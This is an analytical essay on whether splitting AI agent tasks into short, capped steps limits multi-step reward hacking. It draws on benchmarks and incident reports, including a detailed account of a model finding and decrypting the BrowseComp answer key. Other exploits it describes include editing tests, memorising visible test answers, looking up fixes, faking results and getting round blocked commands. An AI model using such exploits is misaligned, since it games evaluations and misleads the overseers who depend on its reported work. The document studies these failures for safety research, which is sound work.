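# Whether Short, Bounded Steps Limit an AI Agent's Capacity for Multi-Step Exploits

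## Bounded steps and the exploits they are meant to prevent

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks on a computer by running commands, editing files and searching the web. Developers often split a long task into many short steps and put limits on each one, mostly because agents make fewer mistakes that way. Some researchers also expect this to make agents safer, because an agent given one small piece of the work, with few tools, little information and little time, may be unable to set up and carry out an elaborate way of cheating. How far this is true depends on what the limits actually block and on how agents come to cheat.

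### How an agent runs

The model reads and writes text in tokens, units about the size of a short word. On its own it can only produce text, so a surrounding program called the harness gives it tools. When the model writes a request in the right format, such as a request to open a file, the harness carries it out and adds the result to what the model reads next. Anthropic uses the word "harness" in this sense for its coding agent, Claude Code. All the text the model works from, including instructions, earlier actions, file contents and results, must fit into its context window, the largest amount of text it can take in at once. The agent also has a workspace, a directory of files that it can read and usually change. The workspace outlasts the run, so a model that starts again with an empty context window can still read the files left there by the last run.

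A turn is one pass through the loop, in which the model produces output and the harness executes any tool calls it contains. In an example from Anthropic, a developer asks the agent to fix the failing tests for a file of login code. Tests are short programs that check whether the code gives the right results. In the first turn, the model runs the tests and three fail. In the second, it reads the login code and the test file. In the third, it edits the code and runs the tests again, and all three pass. In the fourth, it writes a closing message with no tool call, which ends the run.

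Adding a password-reset feature to the same application is a bigger job. The agent has to read the existing code, write tests for the new feature, write the feature, run the tests and report back. It could do all this in one long run, or an orchestrator (an ordinary program or another model) could divide the job and give each part to a separate run. Each of these separate runs is a bounded step, which starts with a chosen set of tools and information and ends at a fixed limit if the agent hasn't finished sooner.

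In *OneDayAgent*, Zheng, Fang and colleagues (2026) built a harness of this kind for everyday office and study tasks. It allows up to six subtasks, 200 passes through the loop and 7,200 seconds. Later subtasks receive the answers and files from earlier ones, but not the full record of how the agent produced them. On 104 tasks with the same underlying model, splitting the work raised the average quality score from 0.771 to 0.804, but the experiment did not measure cheating.

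*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes the extreme case of bounded steps. Its system solved the 20-disk Towers of Hanoi puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. Each model call chose a single move, and several calls voted on each one.

### Caps on length, tools and context

A step cap can limit how long a step lasts, what the agent can do during it, or what the agent knows when the step starts.

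Length is the simplest thing to limit. Developers who build on Claude can set a maximum number of turns or a maximum spend in dollars. Anthropic points out that a maximum of two turns would have stopped the login repair after the reading and before the edit. OpenAI's *Running agents*, a guide for developers who build their own agents, includes an example with a maximum of three turns. According to OpenAI's *Subagents*, a worker in a batch job for the coding agent Codex gets 1,800 seconds by default. Meyerson and colleagues capped each response at 750 tokens because longer responses in their puzzle tended to be confused.

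A length cap works only if nobody lifts it. Claude Code can give part of a job to a subagent, a helper with its own instructions and turn limit. Anthropic explains that when a subagent reaches that limit, the main agent can resume it with its full history, in which case the limit has only paused the work.

Tool caps restrict which actions an agent can take. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex on a developer's own machine has no network access by default and can write only inside the active workspace. In a stricter read-only mode, it can inspect files but not edit them. Claude Code has deny rules that apply even in the permission mode that otherwise approves everything. In Anthropic's developer toolkit, however, a list of "allowed" tools only lets those tools run without an approval prompt, and unlisted tools stay available. An agent that has lost its editing tool but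 kept a command shell can usually still change files through shell commands, unless a sandbox or a permission rule stops them.

Context caps limit the information an agent sees. An ordinary Claude Code subagent starts with a fresh context. It works from a message that summarises its task and does not see the earlier conversation or the files that the main agent has read. The exception is a fork, a subagent that inherits the entire conversation. OpenAI's guide has a milder cap, a filter that passes only the last five items of the history to the model. None of these settings empties the workspace, so carried state, such as files and notes that one step leaves for a later step to read, survives a fresh context unless somebody removes it.

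### Exploits within one step and across several

An exploit, or reward hack, is a way to score well or appear finished without doing the intended work. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents keep extending their own code, uses nearly the same definition. Its graders guard against agents that tamper with the grading or write code that passes the checks without working. In the password-reset task, an agent could write code that recognises the exact test inputs and returns the expected answers, or write tests so easy that almost any code would pass them.

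*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) offers a test for telling these two exploits apart. In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action earns a high reward. In multi-step reward hacking, an undesired strategy runs over several steps, at least two of which are "jointly necessary but individually insufficient" for the overall return. Copying the expected answers into the code is single-step because it needs only the coding step. Writing easy tests and then empty code that passes them is multi-step because the tests deliver no feature by themselves and the empty code would fail proper tests.

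Farquhar and colleagues produced this pair of moves in an experiment on short Python problems. A model first wrote tests and earned reward if they were valid and correct, whether or not they covered the problem. It then wrote code and earned reward for passing its own tests. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely when high reward follows them, the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivial to pass. Its measured reward rose, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests.

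Farquhar and colleagues define a step as ending at each reward, or at each response from the environment that the agent could react to, so every tool call ends a step. A bounded step is longer and can contain dozens of tool calls. The joint-necessity test works for either unit, but its result for the same behaviour can depend on which unit is used.

Suppose the agent completes the password-reset task in ten actions, and a length cap cuts them into pairs.

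| Step | Its two actions | What the exploit adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the login code; read the specification | Nothing |
| 2 | Write the tests; run them to confirm that they fail | The tests check only for a success message |
| 3 | Read the email code; read the database layout | Nothing |
| 4 | Write the feature; run the tests | The code prints the success message and resets no password |
| 5 | Update the documentation; write the report | The report describes a finished feature |

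With a cap of two actions per step, the exploit needs steps 2 and 4 together, so it is a multi-step exploit. With a cap of ten, all ten actions fit in one step and the exploit counts as single-step, although the agent's behaviour is the same. In Meyerson and colleagues' notation, a task of *s* actions cut into subtasks of *m* actions each has *s*/*m* subtasks. Here *s* is 10, so lowering *m* from 10 to 2 turns one step into five. A report that a system shows "no single-step exploits" is therefore of little use unless the length of its steps is known.

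Changing the length of steps can also change what an overseer sees. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) gave a computer-using agent a fixed budget of 20 actions and let each subtask use at most 2, 5, 10 or 20 of them. Of 80 unsafe tasks that the system should have refused, the orchestrator rejected 5 when subtasks were limited to two actions and 15 when one subtask could use the whole budget. With the largest subtasks, the orchestrator had to write out the full plan, such as logging in to a bank and transferring money, whereas with the smallest it gave instructions such as typing a username. Refusing a harmful request is a different problem from preventing an exploit, but the result counts against assuming that shorter steps are safer in every respect.

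### The argument for short steps

Meyerson and colleagues argue in their discussion that steps with a narrow purpose are safer because developers can strictly limit what the model can see and affect, which makes sandboxing and auditing easier. They add that separate agents working on separate steps have less chance to collude. Their experiment does not test these claims. The puzzle offered no reward for cheating, and every prompt already contained the strategy, so no agent had to plan.

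Applied to exploits, the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. A long exploit consists of actions that pay off only in combination, so carrying one out requires planning.
2. Planning requires room within a step: enough turns to explore and act, tools that reach the relevant files, and enough context to keep the plan in view.
3. Step caps remove that room while leaving enough for the intended work.
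4. So an agent confined to tightly capped steps cannot carry out a long exploit.

*SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of software tasks that take agents hours, records several exploit attempts that needed 30 to 40 actions or more, though no attempt on the benchmark earned reward. A cap of ten actions would have interrupted all of those. But the benchmark also casts doubt on premise 3, because attempted exploits used between 0.05 and 0.45 times as many tokens as honest work on the same task. At the bottom of that range, a developer could divide the honest work into twenty equal steps and the exploit would still be short enough to fit inside one of them. Caps on tools or context might still stop it.

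Premise 2 looks like the weakest of the three. An agent needs room to plan, but that room may not have to be inside one step. An early step might leave a plan in a file for a later step to follow, or the orchestrator might do the planning when it divides the task. Training can also teach an agent two actions that work together, even if no step contains a plan for both. A cap limits how much an agent can do before it stops, but it may not shorten the planning horizon, meaning how far ahead the agent can choose present actions for the sake of later ones.

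### Capacity, incentive and propensity

If an agent working in short steps produces no long exploits, it may have been unable to complete one under the caps, it may have had no reward for doing so, or it may have had no tendency to try. The argument above supports only the first explanation, which concerns capacity. The natural way to check capacity is to instruct the agent to cheat and see whether it succeeds under the caps. Tool caps give the clearest cases. For example, a coding step that cannot change the test files cannot weaken the tests, whatever the agent's instructions or training.

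Step caps do not by themselves change an agent's incentives, meaning what training or scoring rewards. If a developer trains an agent on the password-reset task in five two-action steps and credits every step with the final test result, writing easy tests in step 2 raises that step's reward. The incentive depends on the optimisation horizon, which is the number of steps, counting the present one, whose rewards influence the training of the present action. Farquhar and colleagues propose a training method, MONA, that cuts this horizon to a single step, so that no later step's reward counts. In their Python experiment, each attempt had only two steps, each a single response from the model, yet ordinary reinforcement learning still taught the exploit that linked them.

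Propensity is what an agent tends to do when it has the opportunity. Rewards influence propensity but do not fully determine it, and Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that removing the incentive for multi-step exploits does not guarantee their absence. An accident in another of their experiments shows that a model may not do what it is rewarded for. The model rewrote loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decided on each loan from the rewritten text, with a penalty for mentioning nationality. In one run the researchers got the sign of the penalty wrong and so rewarded mentions of nationality. The model still did not name the nationality, but conveyed it through the wording of the summary, as it had under the correct penalty. The researchers' best guess is that the model was already disinclined to mention nationality before training.

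## How limits on length, tools and context block a long exploit

To cheat on a long task, an agent has to find a weakness in the grading, reach it, and use it before the run ends. A length cap leaves less time for this, a tool cap removes some of the actions it could use, and a context cap hides facts about the grader or later parts of the task. Researchers have tried each kind of restriction on working agents, and some clearly worked much better than others. They mostly restricted whole runs, so the results apply only roughly to bounded steps.

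### Less time to search

Agents often try to do the task as intended first and look for an exploit only when that fails. A length cap can prevent this kind of exploit by ending the run before the agent starts looking.

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) came close to testing this. They took tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs in open-source software, and altered the tests to contradict the written instructions. For example, if the instructions imply that a function returns 2, an altered test might require 3. A solution that follows the instructions can't pass, so every pass counts as cheating. Letting agents submit up to ten times, with feedback on the tests they had failed, raised the average cheating rate from 33% to 38%. It also raised the pass rate on the original, solvable bugs from 80% to 83%.

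A limit of one submission would therefore prevent about one cheat in eight, and it would also hinder some honest work. This limit is also loose, because the agents could take up to 50 turns. The experiment doesn't show what a limit of five or ten turns would do.

For some models, letting agents stop and flag a task for a human reduced cheating far more than a limit did. When Zhong and colleagues added this option, GPT-5's cheating rate on one set of altered tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and that of OpenAI's o3 fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. The option left the agents just as able to cheat, so the drop reflects a change in their tendency to do so.

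*SWE-Marathon* offers a rougher comparison of the same model in two harnesses. GPT-5.5 used a median of 0.4 million tokens per attempt in a harness called Terminus 2 and 4.8 million in OpenAI's Codex. Among the failed attempts that the researchers could classify, reward hacking accounted for 57% in Terminus 2 and 24% in Codex. The harnesses differ in more than length, and cheating may itself have shortened some runs, since an agent that cheats can finish early. Still, the model was evidently able to attempt reward hacking in runs that were typically one-twelfth as long.

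Whether the agent knows about the cap may also matter. *SWE-Marathon* did not tell agents their time limit, and notes that an agent that knew it might pace its work differently. An agent that knows it has only ten actions could skip the honest attempt and go straight for a shortcut, so the cap would make the exploit happen sooner. Neither study tested this.

### Missing tools

A tool cap stops an exploit only if it removes every action that would do the job, and finding them all is hard.

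Zhong and colleagues made the test files read-only. This reduced cheating most in models such as Claude Opus 4.1, because on one set of altered tasks the Claude models did more than 79% of their cheating by editing the tests. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider mix of methods, and read-only files block only one of them. An agent can still write code that recognises a particular test, changes its answer depending on how often it has run, or creates a special value that compares as equal to anything. The restriction interfered little with honest work, because agents could still read the tests.

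Restricting internet access has a larger measured effect. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Naman Jain of Cursor, which makes a coding tool, studied agents on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of bugs that developers had already fixed in public. An agent with web access can look up the fix, and an agent with the project's full history can sometimes find it there. A second model checked 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 and judged that 63% of the successful ones had retrieved the fix. When Jain deleted the history and blocked all network access except to approved sites for software packages, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

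If 63% of Opus 4.8's successes came from lookups, it looked up the answer on about 55 of every 100 tasks. Its score fell by only 14 points when lookups became much harder, so it could apparently fix around three-quarters of those bugs without the answer, unless some leaks remained open. For this model, the tool cap removed a common exploit and left most of the intended work within reach. The argument for step caps depends on caps having this effect.

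Other evidence supports this. NIST, the US standards institute, describes a test by the company Scale AI in which models looked up benchmark answers online. Blocking Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks, lowered their performance by about 15%. Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) also provides evidence that models cheat less in environments that are harder to exploit. Zhong and colleagues found that models cheated more on SWE-bench when they had fuller sets of tools, although they suspect this is partly because developers mostly train models in harnesses with tools.

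However, a blocked agent may look for another route. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes several cases. When developers of the Qwen models blocked certain GitHub actions, their agents tried to get round the block with other commands. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face and several other victims, apparently to cheat on tests. A list of forbidden commands therefore limits an agent less than Jain's arrangement, which denies network access by default and makes a few exceptions, though even that arrangement depends on a barrier the agent cannot break.

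### What the agent doesn't know

Hiding the grader can work better than either of the other limits. When Zhong and colleagues hid the test files completely, the cheating rate fell almost to zero, because an agent can hardly write code to satisfy a contradictory test it has never seen. But scores on the original, solvable bugs also fell, because honest programmers use tests to find errors in their code.

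*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the evaluation group METR, reports that an early version of o3 reward hacked more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, as on HCAST, a broader set of mostly software tasks. On RE-Bench the model could read the entire scoring function. METR suggests that this made the function easier to bypass and may also have put the idea of bypassing it into the model's context. It adds that RE-Bench tasks may be harder and that the two sets used different harnesses, so the visible scoring code may account for only part of the gap.

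A context cap also cannot remove what the model learned in training or what it can work out. In one of METR's programming tasks, agents often assumed that the answers were stored somewhere and wrote code to read them, although there were none. Jain describes an agent that tried to reproduce a reported bug with a program already installed on the machine. The program worked correctly, so the agent inferred, without being told, that somebody had fixed the bug, and it went looking for the fix.

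An agent can guess the later steps just as easily. In the password-reset example, the agent that writes the tests might not be told that a later step will write the feature and run those tests, which removes one reason to make the tests easy. But programmers commonly write tests before code, and a capable model will probably expect that.

A cap on context can also remove warnings against cheating along with temptations to cheat. Zhong and colleagues tested GPT-5 on altered versions of short programming problems. When they changed only the wording of the instructions, its cheating rate fell from 92% to 1%. The strictest wording asked the model to stop if a test contradicted the specification and not to force the code to pass. An orchestrator that shortens those instructions to "write the function and pass the tests" caps the context but may make the exploit more likely.

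### Six actions under a cap of two

A small calculation shows why splitting a task could help so much in theory. Suppose an exploit takes six actions, each of which depends on the one before, and the harness ends every step after two actions. The exploit then needs three steps in a row. Suppose too that each step starts fresh and has a probability of 0.1 of joining in, which means choosing the same exploit and carrying out the right two actions. The probability that all three steps join in is

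0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001.

Without the cap, one agent decides once and then carries out all six actions, so the probability of a completed exploit is 0.1. Over a thousand tasks, the expected number of completed exploits is one with the cap and a hundred without it.

If an exploit needs *n* steps and each contributes to it with probability *p*, the chance of a complete exploit is *p* to the power *n*. In this example, that chance is 0.01 with a cap of three actions per step and 0.000001 with a cap of one.

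Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the three decisions are independent. Decisions made by three runs of the same model on parts of the same task probably aren't, and if the same feature of the task prompts all three runs to cheat, the probability can rise back to as much as 0.1.

The example also assumes no carried state, meaning that later steps cannot read the effects of the first step. Those effects still have to last, or there would be no exploit to complete. A harness could meet both conditions by sending each step's output straight to the grader. In an ordinary shared workspace, however, the second step could open the altered files and use them to decide what to do next.

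Finally, the agent must be unable to combine the six actions into fewer. This is a strong assumption for any agent with a command shell, which can run a script of dozens of commands as one action. If the whole exploit fits into a script, any one of the three steps is enough to carry it out. The probability that the exploit happens in at least one step is 1 − 0.9³, or 0.271. That is higher than the 0.1 for a single uncapped agent, because splitting the task creates three separate occasions to decide whether to attempt the exploit.

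The calculation may understate the cap's benefit because it gives a capped step and an uncapped agent the same 0.1 probability of starting an exploit. A step that can carry out only a third of the exploit, and cannot rely on the other steps, might be less likely to start than an agent that can finish it. Nobody has measured either probability for a real agent under these conditions, so the example mainly shows which assumptions the benefit depends on.

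### The BrowseComp answer key

In March 2026, Anthropic described an unusually long exploit by its model Claude Opus 4.6. The model was working on BrowseComp, a benchmark of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. The answer key is public but encrypted so that an ordinary search won't reveal the answers.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a document describing the model's abilities and safety tests, reports that an orchestrator divided each question among subagents. The orchestrator had no tools and could only start subagents, which could search the web, open pages and run code. Each subagent had a context window of 200,000 tokens. The orchestrator could use a million tokens in total, and whenever its context reached 50,000 tokens, the harness replaced the older material with a summary.

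*Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption*, an article on the news site The Decoder, retells Anthropic's account. The model began with an ordinary search. In one case it used about 30 million tokens across dozens of platforms and twelve languages, and hundreds of searches failed. It then began to suspect that somebody had written the question as a test, because it was oddly specific.

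Next it tried to identify the test. It considered GAIA, another benchmark for AI agents, and ruled it out after checking 122 of its questions. It worked through other benchmarks and sent subagents to find BrowseComp and how to decrypt its answers. The public source code contained both the decryption method and the password. The XOR cipher combines each piece of the text with a piece of the key. Repeating the operation reverses it, so anyone with the key can read the answers.

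The model wrote a program to decrypt the answers, but its web tool could not handle the format of the encrypted file. The model then found another copy on Hugging Face, downloaded it and decrypted all 1,266 answers. In one of the two successful cases it confirmed the answer with a normal web search before submitting it, while in the other it submitted the decrypted answer directly.

Those two cases are 0.16% of the questions. On 16 more, the model tried the same approach and failed, usually because it could not read the file or a site required a login. So the model attempted this exploit on 18 questions, or 1.4%, and about one attempt in nine succeeded. In four cases the model abandoned its original search to look for the benchmark and gave no usable answer.

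Anthropic does not regard this as a failure of the model's values, because nobody had told the model where it could or couldn't search. It still fits the definition of an exploit, since the model got answers without doing the research that the questions were meant to test. NIST likewise counts a solution to an evaluation as cheating if it defeats the evaluator's intent, even if it breaks no stated rule.

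### Which cap would have stopped it

The exploit had four stages, and the caps would have interfered with it at different points.

| Stage | Length cap | Tool cap | Context cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search | A total of 10 million tokens would have ended the 30-million-token case here | Would have stopped the honest search too | No effect |
| Suspicion of a test | Too late for that case, unless the budget was nearly spent | No effect | Hiding the failed searches might have prevented the suspicion, but the question itself was a clue |
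| Identifying BrowseComp | Might have run out while the model checked other benchmarks | Blocking the benchmark's source code would have stopped it | Keeping subagents' findings from the orchestrator might have stopped it |
| Decrypting the key | Probably too late, since this stage was short | Blocking code execution, or every copy of the file, would probably have stopped it | Separating the password from the encrypted file would have stopped it |

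A limit of 10 million tokens is realistic, because Anthropic used it for the runs in which a single agent answered the questions. It would have stopped the longer case well before the model changed its approach, but it would also have stopped any honest search that needed more tokens. Anthropic found that accuracy on very hard questions improved considerably as the limit rose from one million to ten million tokens, while most questions did not use the full allowance. A tight limit therefore reduces accuracy most on the hard questions, where the model was also most likely to turn to the answer key.

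Limiting tools looks more precise, since a model can research a question without opening the benchmark's own source code. Jain could deny almost all network access because fixing a bug rarely requires the open web. But BrowseComp tests web research, so allowing only approved sites would defeat its purpose. A list of blocked sites will miss copies in unexpected places, and Anthropic later had to extend the one it used. Removing code execution would be more reliable, but Anthropic made code execution part of its standard set-up for complex searches because it improved the results.

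A context cap cannot remove the clue in the question, because an agent has to read the question to answer it, and a few sentences were enough to suggest a benchmark. Clearing the context after every hundred searches would have erased the long record of failure that came before the change of approach, but it is unclear whether the model would then have suspected a benchmark. The attempts on 18 different questions did not share a conversation, so the model could at least reach the same idea repeatedly from separate starts.

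### Capped subagents and an uncapped orchestrator

The subagents in this case were bounded steps in most respects, since each had its own context window and its own part of the work. The orchestrator's tools were severely limited, and it could not open a web page or run code. These limits did not prevent the exploit, because the orchestrator could delegate to a subagent whatever it could not do itself.

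In the six-action example, suppose the orchestrator chooses the exploit with probability 0.1 and then gives three subagents two actions each. The subagents only have to follow instructions, not arrive at the plan independently, and the instructions can look harmless, such as finding the source code for a benchmark, explaining how it reads its data, or running a program on a file. If each subagent complies with probability 0.95, the exploit succeeds with probability 0.1 × 0.95³, or about 0.086. The cap on subagents then reduces the risk by about a seventh, compared with a hundredfold reduction when the steps were independent. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* found a related problem, in which an orchestrator was less likely to reject harmful requests when it handed them out in small pieces.

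Length caps on subagents have the same weakness. When one subagent reaches its limit, the orchestrator can start another with a summary of the results so far. The search reached 30 million tokens, so the orchestrator's own limit of a million evidently did not cover the subagents' work.

Anthropic's figures are consistent with this pattern. Anthropic found unintended solutions on 11 of the 1,266 questions (0.87%) in the runs with subagents, and on three (0.24%) in the best single-agent configuration. The Decoder presents these percentages as rates of the decryption strategy, but they match the system card's counts of all unintended solutions, only two of which were decryptions.

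The others probably came from answers that had leaked onto the web, which an agent can find without looking for them. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) separates such leaks into three levels, from mildest to most serious: search results reveal the benchmark's name, the agent finds the text the question was based on, or it finds the answer itself. An agent that stumbles on a leaked answer needs no plan, whereas the decryption took a long series of dependent actions. The gap between 0.87% and 0.24% is therefore mostly evidence about exposure to leaks and only weak evidence about long exploits.

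The subagent runs may have had a higher rate because they could use more tokens in total and have several subagents search at once, which gave them more chances to come across an answer. The numbers are also small. If both arrangements were equally prone to unintended solutions, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 3 would occur by chance about 6% of the time. Anthropic also says the three single-agent cases are in addition to those an earlier check had caught, so the true single-agent total may be higher.

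Even so, the comparison provides no evidence that dividing the work among bounded subagents made unintended solutions rarer. Anthropic later blocked the leaks and reran the 11 affected questions, and the system answered eight correctly. As with Jain's coding tasks, the agents could often solve the problems as intended once the shortcut was removed.

Some limits on subagents do constrain the orchestrator. If no subagent can run code, the orchestrator cannot get code run by delegating it. Dividing tools among subagents is a weaker limit, because a subagent that can download a file may pass its contents through the orchestrator to another that can run a program. A length cap has to cover the whole task, for example through a shared token budget or a maximum number of subagents. OneDayAgent's limit on subtasks is one such cap. A shared budget also limits honest work, and an orchestrator that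 uses little of it on the honest attempt could still have enough left for an exploit that needs few tokens.

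## Exploit rates in longer tasks

If agents need room to plan long exploits, they should cheat more on long tasks than on short ones. Two benchmarks published in 2026 show roughly that pattern, and in a third, agents often tried to cheat on tasks that last for hours. All three concern the length of the task, whereas a step cap shortens each run without shortening the task. The results therefore support step caps only if agents cheat more on longer tasks because they have more room to plan.

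### Chains of one to seven tasks

In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman tested 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek on four kinds of work: preparing data and training a simple model on it, tracing a fault through server logs, speeding up a program, and rebuilding a dataset from its parts. An agent can do the tasks separately or in a chain, where each task uses files from the previous one. Each model ran five chains of each length from one to seven tasks.

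Exploits were rare in chains of one or two tasks and somewhat more common in chains of three or four. The rate jumped to an average of 8.1% at five tasks, then levelled off or fell slightly in longer chains. If each chain counts once, 8.1% is only about five exploits in 65 chains, and five chains per model are far too few to judge any one model at any one length.

On the first four tasks, agents can check their own output, for example by counting records or comparing a file with its specification. In all four kinds of work, the fifth task is the first that the grader scores on something the agent cannot see, such as a hidden part of the data. Thaman attributes the jump in exploit rate to this change. But a chain of five is also longer than a chain of four, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the hidden check from the effect of length.

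If length mattered only because each extra task gave the agent another chance to cheat, with the same probability each time, the exploit rate would climb smoothly with length. A rate of 8.1% over five tasks implies about 1.7% per task, so the rate would rise from 1.7% at length one to about 11% at length seven. A jump followed by a plateau is better explained by the hidden checks.

Hidden checks probably explain only part of why exploits are more common in longer chains. Thaman also built chains from very small tasks, such as validating dates and comparing version numbers, where the agent can check its own answers. Exploits became more common as these chains grew too, although the average at length five was only 2.3%. A cleaner experiment would put a hidden check in the second task of a short chain and leave hidden checks out of a long one.

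The most common kind of exploit, 31% of the total, was skipping or faking part of the required sequence of work. In one run, DeepSeek-R1-Zero was supposed to train a model but instead reported made-up accuracy figures, citing lack of time. An exploit like this requires a task with stages to skip, but not a plan that spans several tasks, since the agent faked the result within a single one.

### Harder versions and restricted access

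Thaman made a harder version of every task, with up to ten times as much data, more misleading files, stricter rules and tighter limits on time and memory. The available exploits stayed the same. All 13 models used exploits more often on the harder versions, and their average rate doubled from 4.6% to 9.2%. The rate for OpenAI's o3 rose from 11.8% to 19.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which never used exploits on the standard versions, reached 1.8% and 1.2%, although increases that small could be due to chance.

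Successful honest runs took a median of 23 tool calls on the harder versions and 12 on the standard ones, which suggests that agents cheat more when honest work takes more effort. But the harder versions also contained more hidden checks, so, as with the chains, the effects of effort and hidden checks are hard to separate. The harder versions also allowed less time, which hints that a step cap too tight for the honest work might push an agent towards an exploit.

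Exploit rates differed more between models than between versions of the task. On the same tasks, DeepSeek-V3 cheated in 0.6% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Zero in 13.9%. The two models share an architecture and their initial training, but R1-Zero's later training relied on reinforcement learning.

Thaman also tried four ways of making the environment harder to exploit. Reduced file access, the closest of the four to a step cap, let the agent see only the inputs for the current task and read-only copies of any earlier outputs it needed. This also removed leftover files that might contain answers.

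| Change to the environment | Exploit rate |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Randomised file names or markers in each task | 5.2% |
| A check on the work at every step | 4.4% |
| Reduced file access | 4.1% |
| Stricter grading, with the grader out of the agent's reach | 3.8% |
| All four together | 0.8% |

Reducing file access alone prevented more than a third of the exploits. With all four changes, the exploit rate fell slightly below the 1.3% expected if the changes worked independently, and agents completed almost as many tasks as before (82.8%, down from 83.2%). This is good evidence for limiting what an agent can access, but none of the four changes shortened a run, so it is no evidence for shorter steps.

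### Visible and hidden tests

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures a task's length by the amount of code it requires. Its 30 tasks range from a reader for a common data format, at about 1,500 lines, to an operating system kernel, at about 110,000. The agent can see one set of tests, each of which checks a single feature. A hidden set checks the same features in combination. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a hidden test does both in one query.

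The measure is the difference between the two pass rates:

gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

Agents passed nearly all the visible tests on programs of every size, but the gap tended to be larger on bigger programs. The 90th-percentile gap, which only one run in ten exceeds, grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size. The largest gap was 21 points among programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those over 25,000. Code size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21), since some small programs have features that interact in difficult ways and some large ones divide neatly into parts.

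Zhao and colleagues call this difference the reward hacking gap, but it can be large even when the agent did not plan an exploit. In the database task, agents often wrote separate code for each feature. Each piece worked by itself, but the code for grouping rows could not find columns from a joined table. One such database passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues do not regard this kind of failure as deliberate, and when they sorted the failures by type, deliberate exploits were rare.

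The longer tasks did produce a few exploits. Asked to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run, OpenAI's Codex wrote a genuine one that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later in the same search, it produced a version that relied on memorised answers to the visible tests, which passed 97% of those and none of the hidden ones. The exploit survived partly because the program running the search, which was separate from the agent, selected the version with the higher visible score.

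The best reason not to treat the gap as evidence of planning comes from a compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision. Its developers used a different collection of tests, so neither they nor the model could have tailored it to the visible tests in *SpecBench*. It still passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones, a gap of 14.5 points. Most of the failures occurred because the compiler accepted invalid programs, which the developers' tests had never covered.

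Weaker models also had larger gaps than stronger ones. Elaborate plans take skill, so if they caused most of the gap, one might expect stronger models to have the larger gaps. This isn't conclusive, because weaker models are also less able to complete the task legitimately and may therefore be more likely to try an exploit.

*SpecBench* also shows that capping each run does not prevent large gaps. The whole search typically took two to four hours, but Zhao and colleagues split it into bounded steps by stopping each agent run after 10 minutes, or 20 on compiler tasks. They did not test longer runs, so the caps might have made the gaps smaller or larger.

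### Attempts in tasks that take hours

*SWE-Marathon* has 20 projects, each of which would take a human expert an estimated 40 to 400 hours. The researchers ran every project five times with each of 13 combinations of model and harness, for a total of 1,300 runs. They used a language model to help review each run for signs of cheating.

In 13.8% of the runs (179), the agent made at least one move towards an exploit, and in 10.2% (132) it submitted work containing a clear bypass of the grader. About three-quarters of the runs with an attempt therefore ended in a submitted bypass. The graders caught all 132, so none earned reward. The true rates may be higher, since the review could miss an exploit that left no trace.

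The rates varied widely between models. GPT-5.5 submitted a bypass in 26.0% of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 22.0%, compared with 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 0% for MiniMax M2.7. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted 96 of the 132 bypasses. The other seven models submitted 36 in 900 runs, or 4%.

Agents turned to exploits at very different points in a run. On one project, Gemini 3.1 Pro decided after about 25 actions that the honest work was infeasible and began to plan a bypass. On another, GPT-5.5 gave up on part of the honest work at around action 513. A cap of 50 actions would have ended the GPT-5.5 run long before that point. But if the next run started with the same unfinished code and the same demanding goal, the agent would still have had the same reason to cheat.

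If an honest run took 7.6 million tokens, the median across all runs, an exploit on the same project would use 0.05 to 0.45 times as many, or about 0.4 to 3.4 million. An exploit can therefore be long enough to need planning and still be much shorter than an honest run.

*SWE-Marathon* has no short tasks for comparison, so its 13.8% rate cannot show that long tasks lead to more exploit attempts. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) studies agents that choose among several possible next actions. In that study, a model acting as judge found reward hacking in 17 of 2,300 passing attempts, or 0.7%. Comparing the two rates doesn't help much, because the 0.7% covers only attempts that passed, and the rate among passing attempts in *SWE-Marathon* is zero.

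### Why longer tasks might show more exploits

At least four things could make exploits more common in longer tasks. Shorter steps would affect each of them differently.

A longer task gives an agent more chances to cheat or stumble on a weakness. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta et al., 2026) planted exploits in text games, including a file that held the answer to Wordle, a game of guessing a five-letter word. When models played ten games in a row and remembered the earlier ones, they often played several before first opening the file. Dividing a task into short steps doesn't remove these chances, and may add some if the agent decides afresh at each step whether to cheat.

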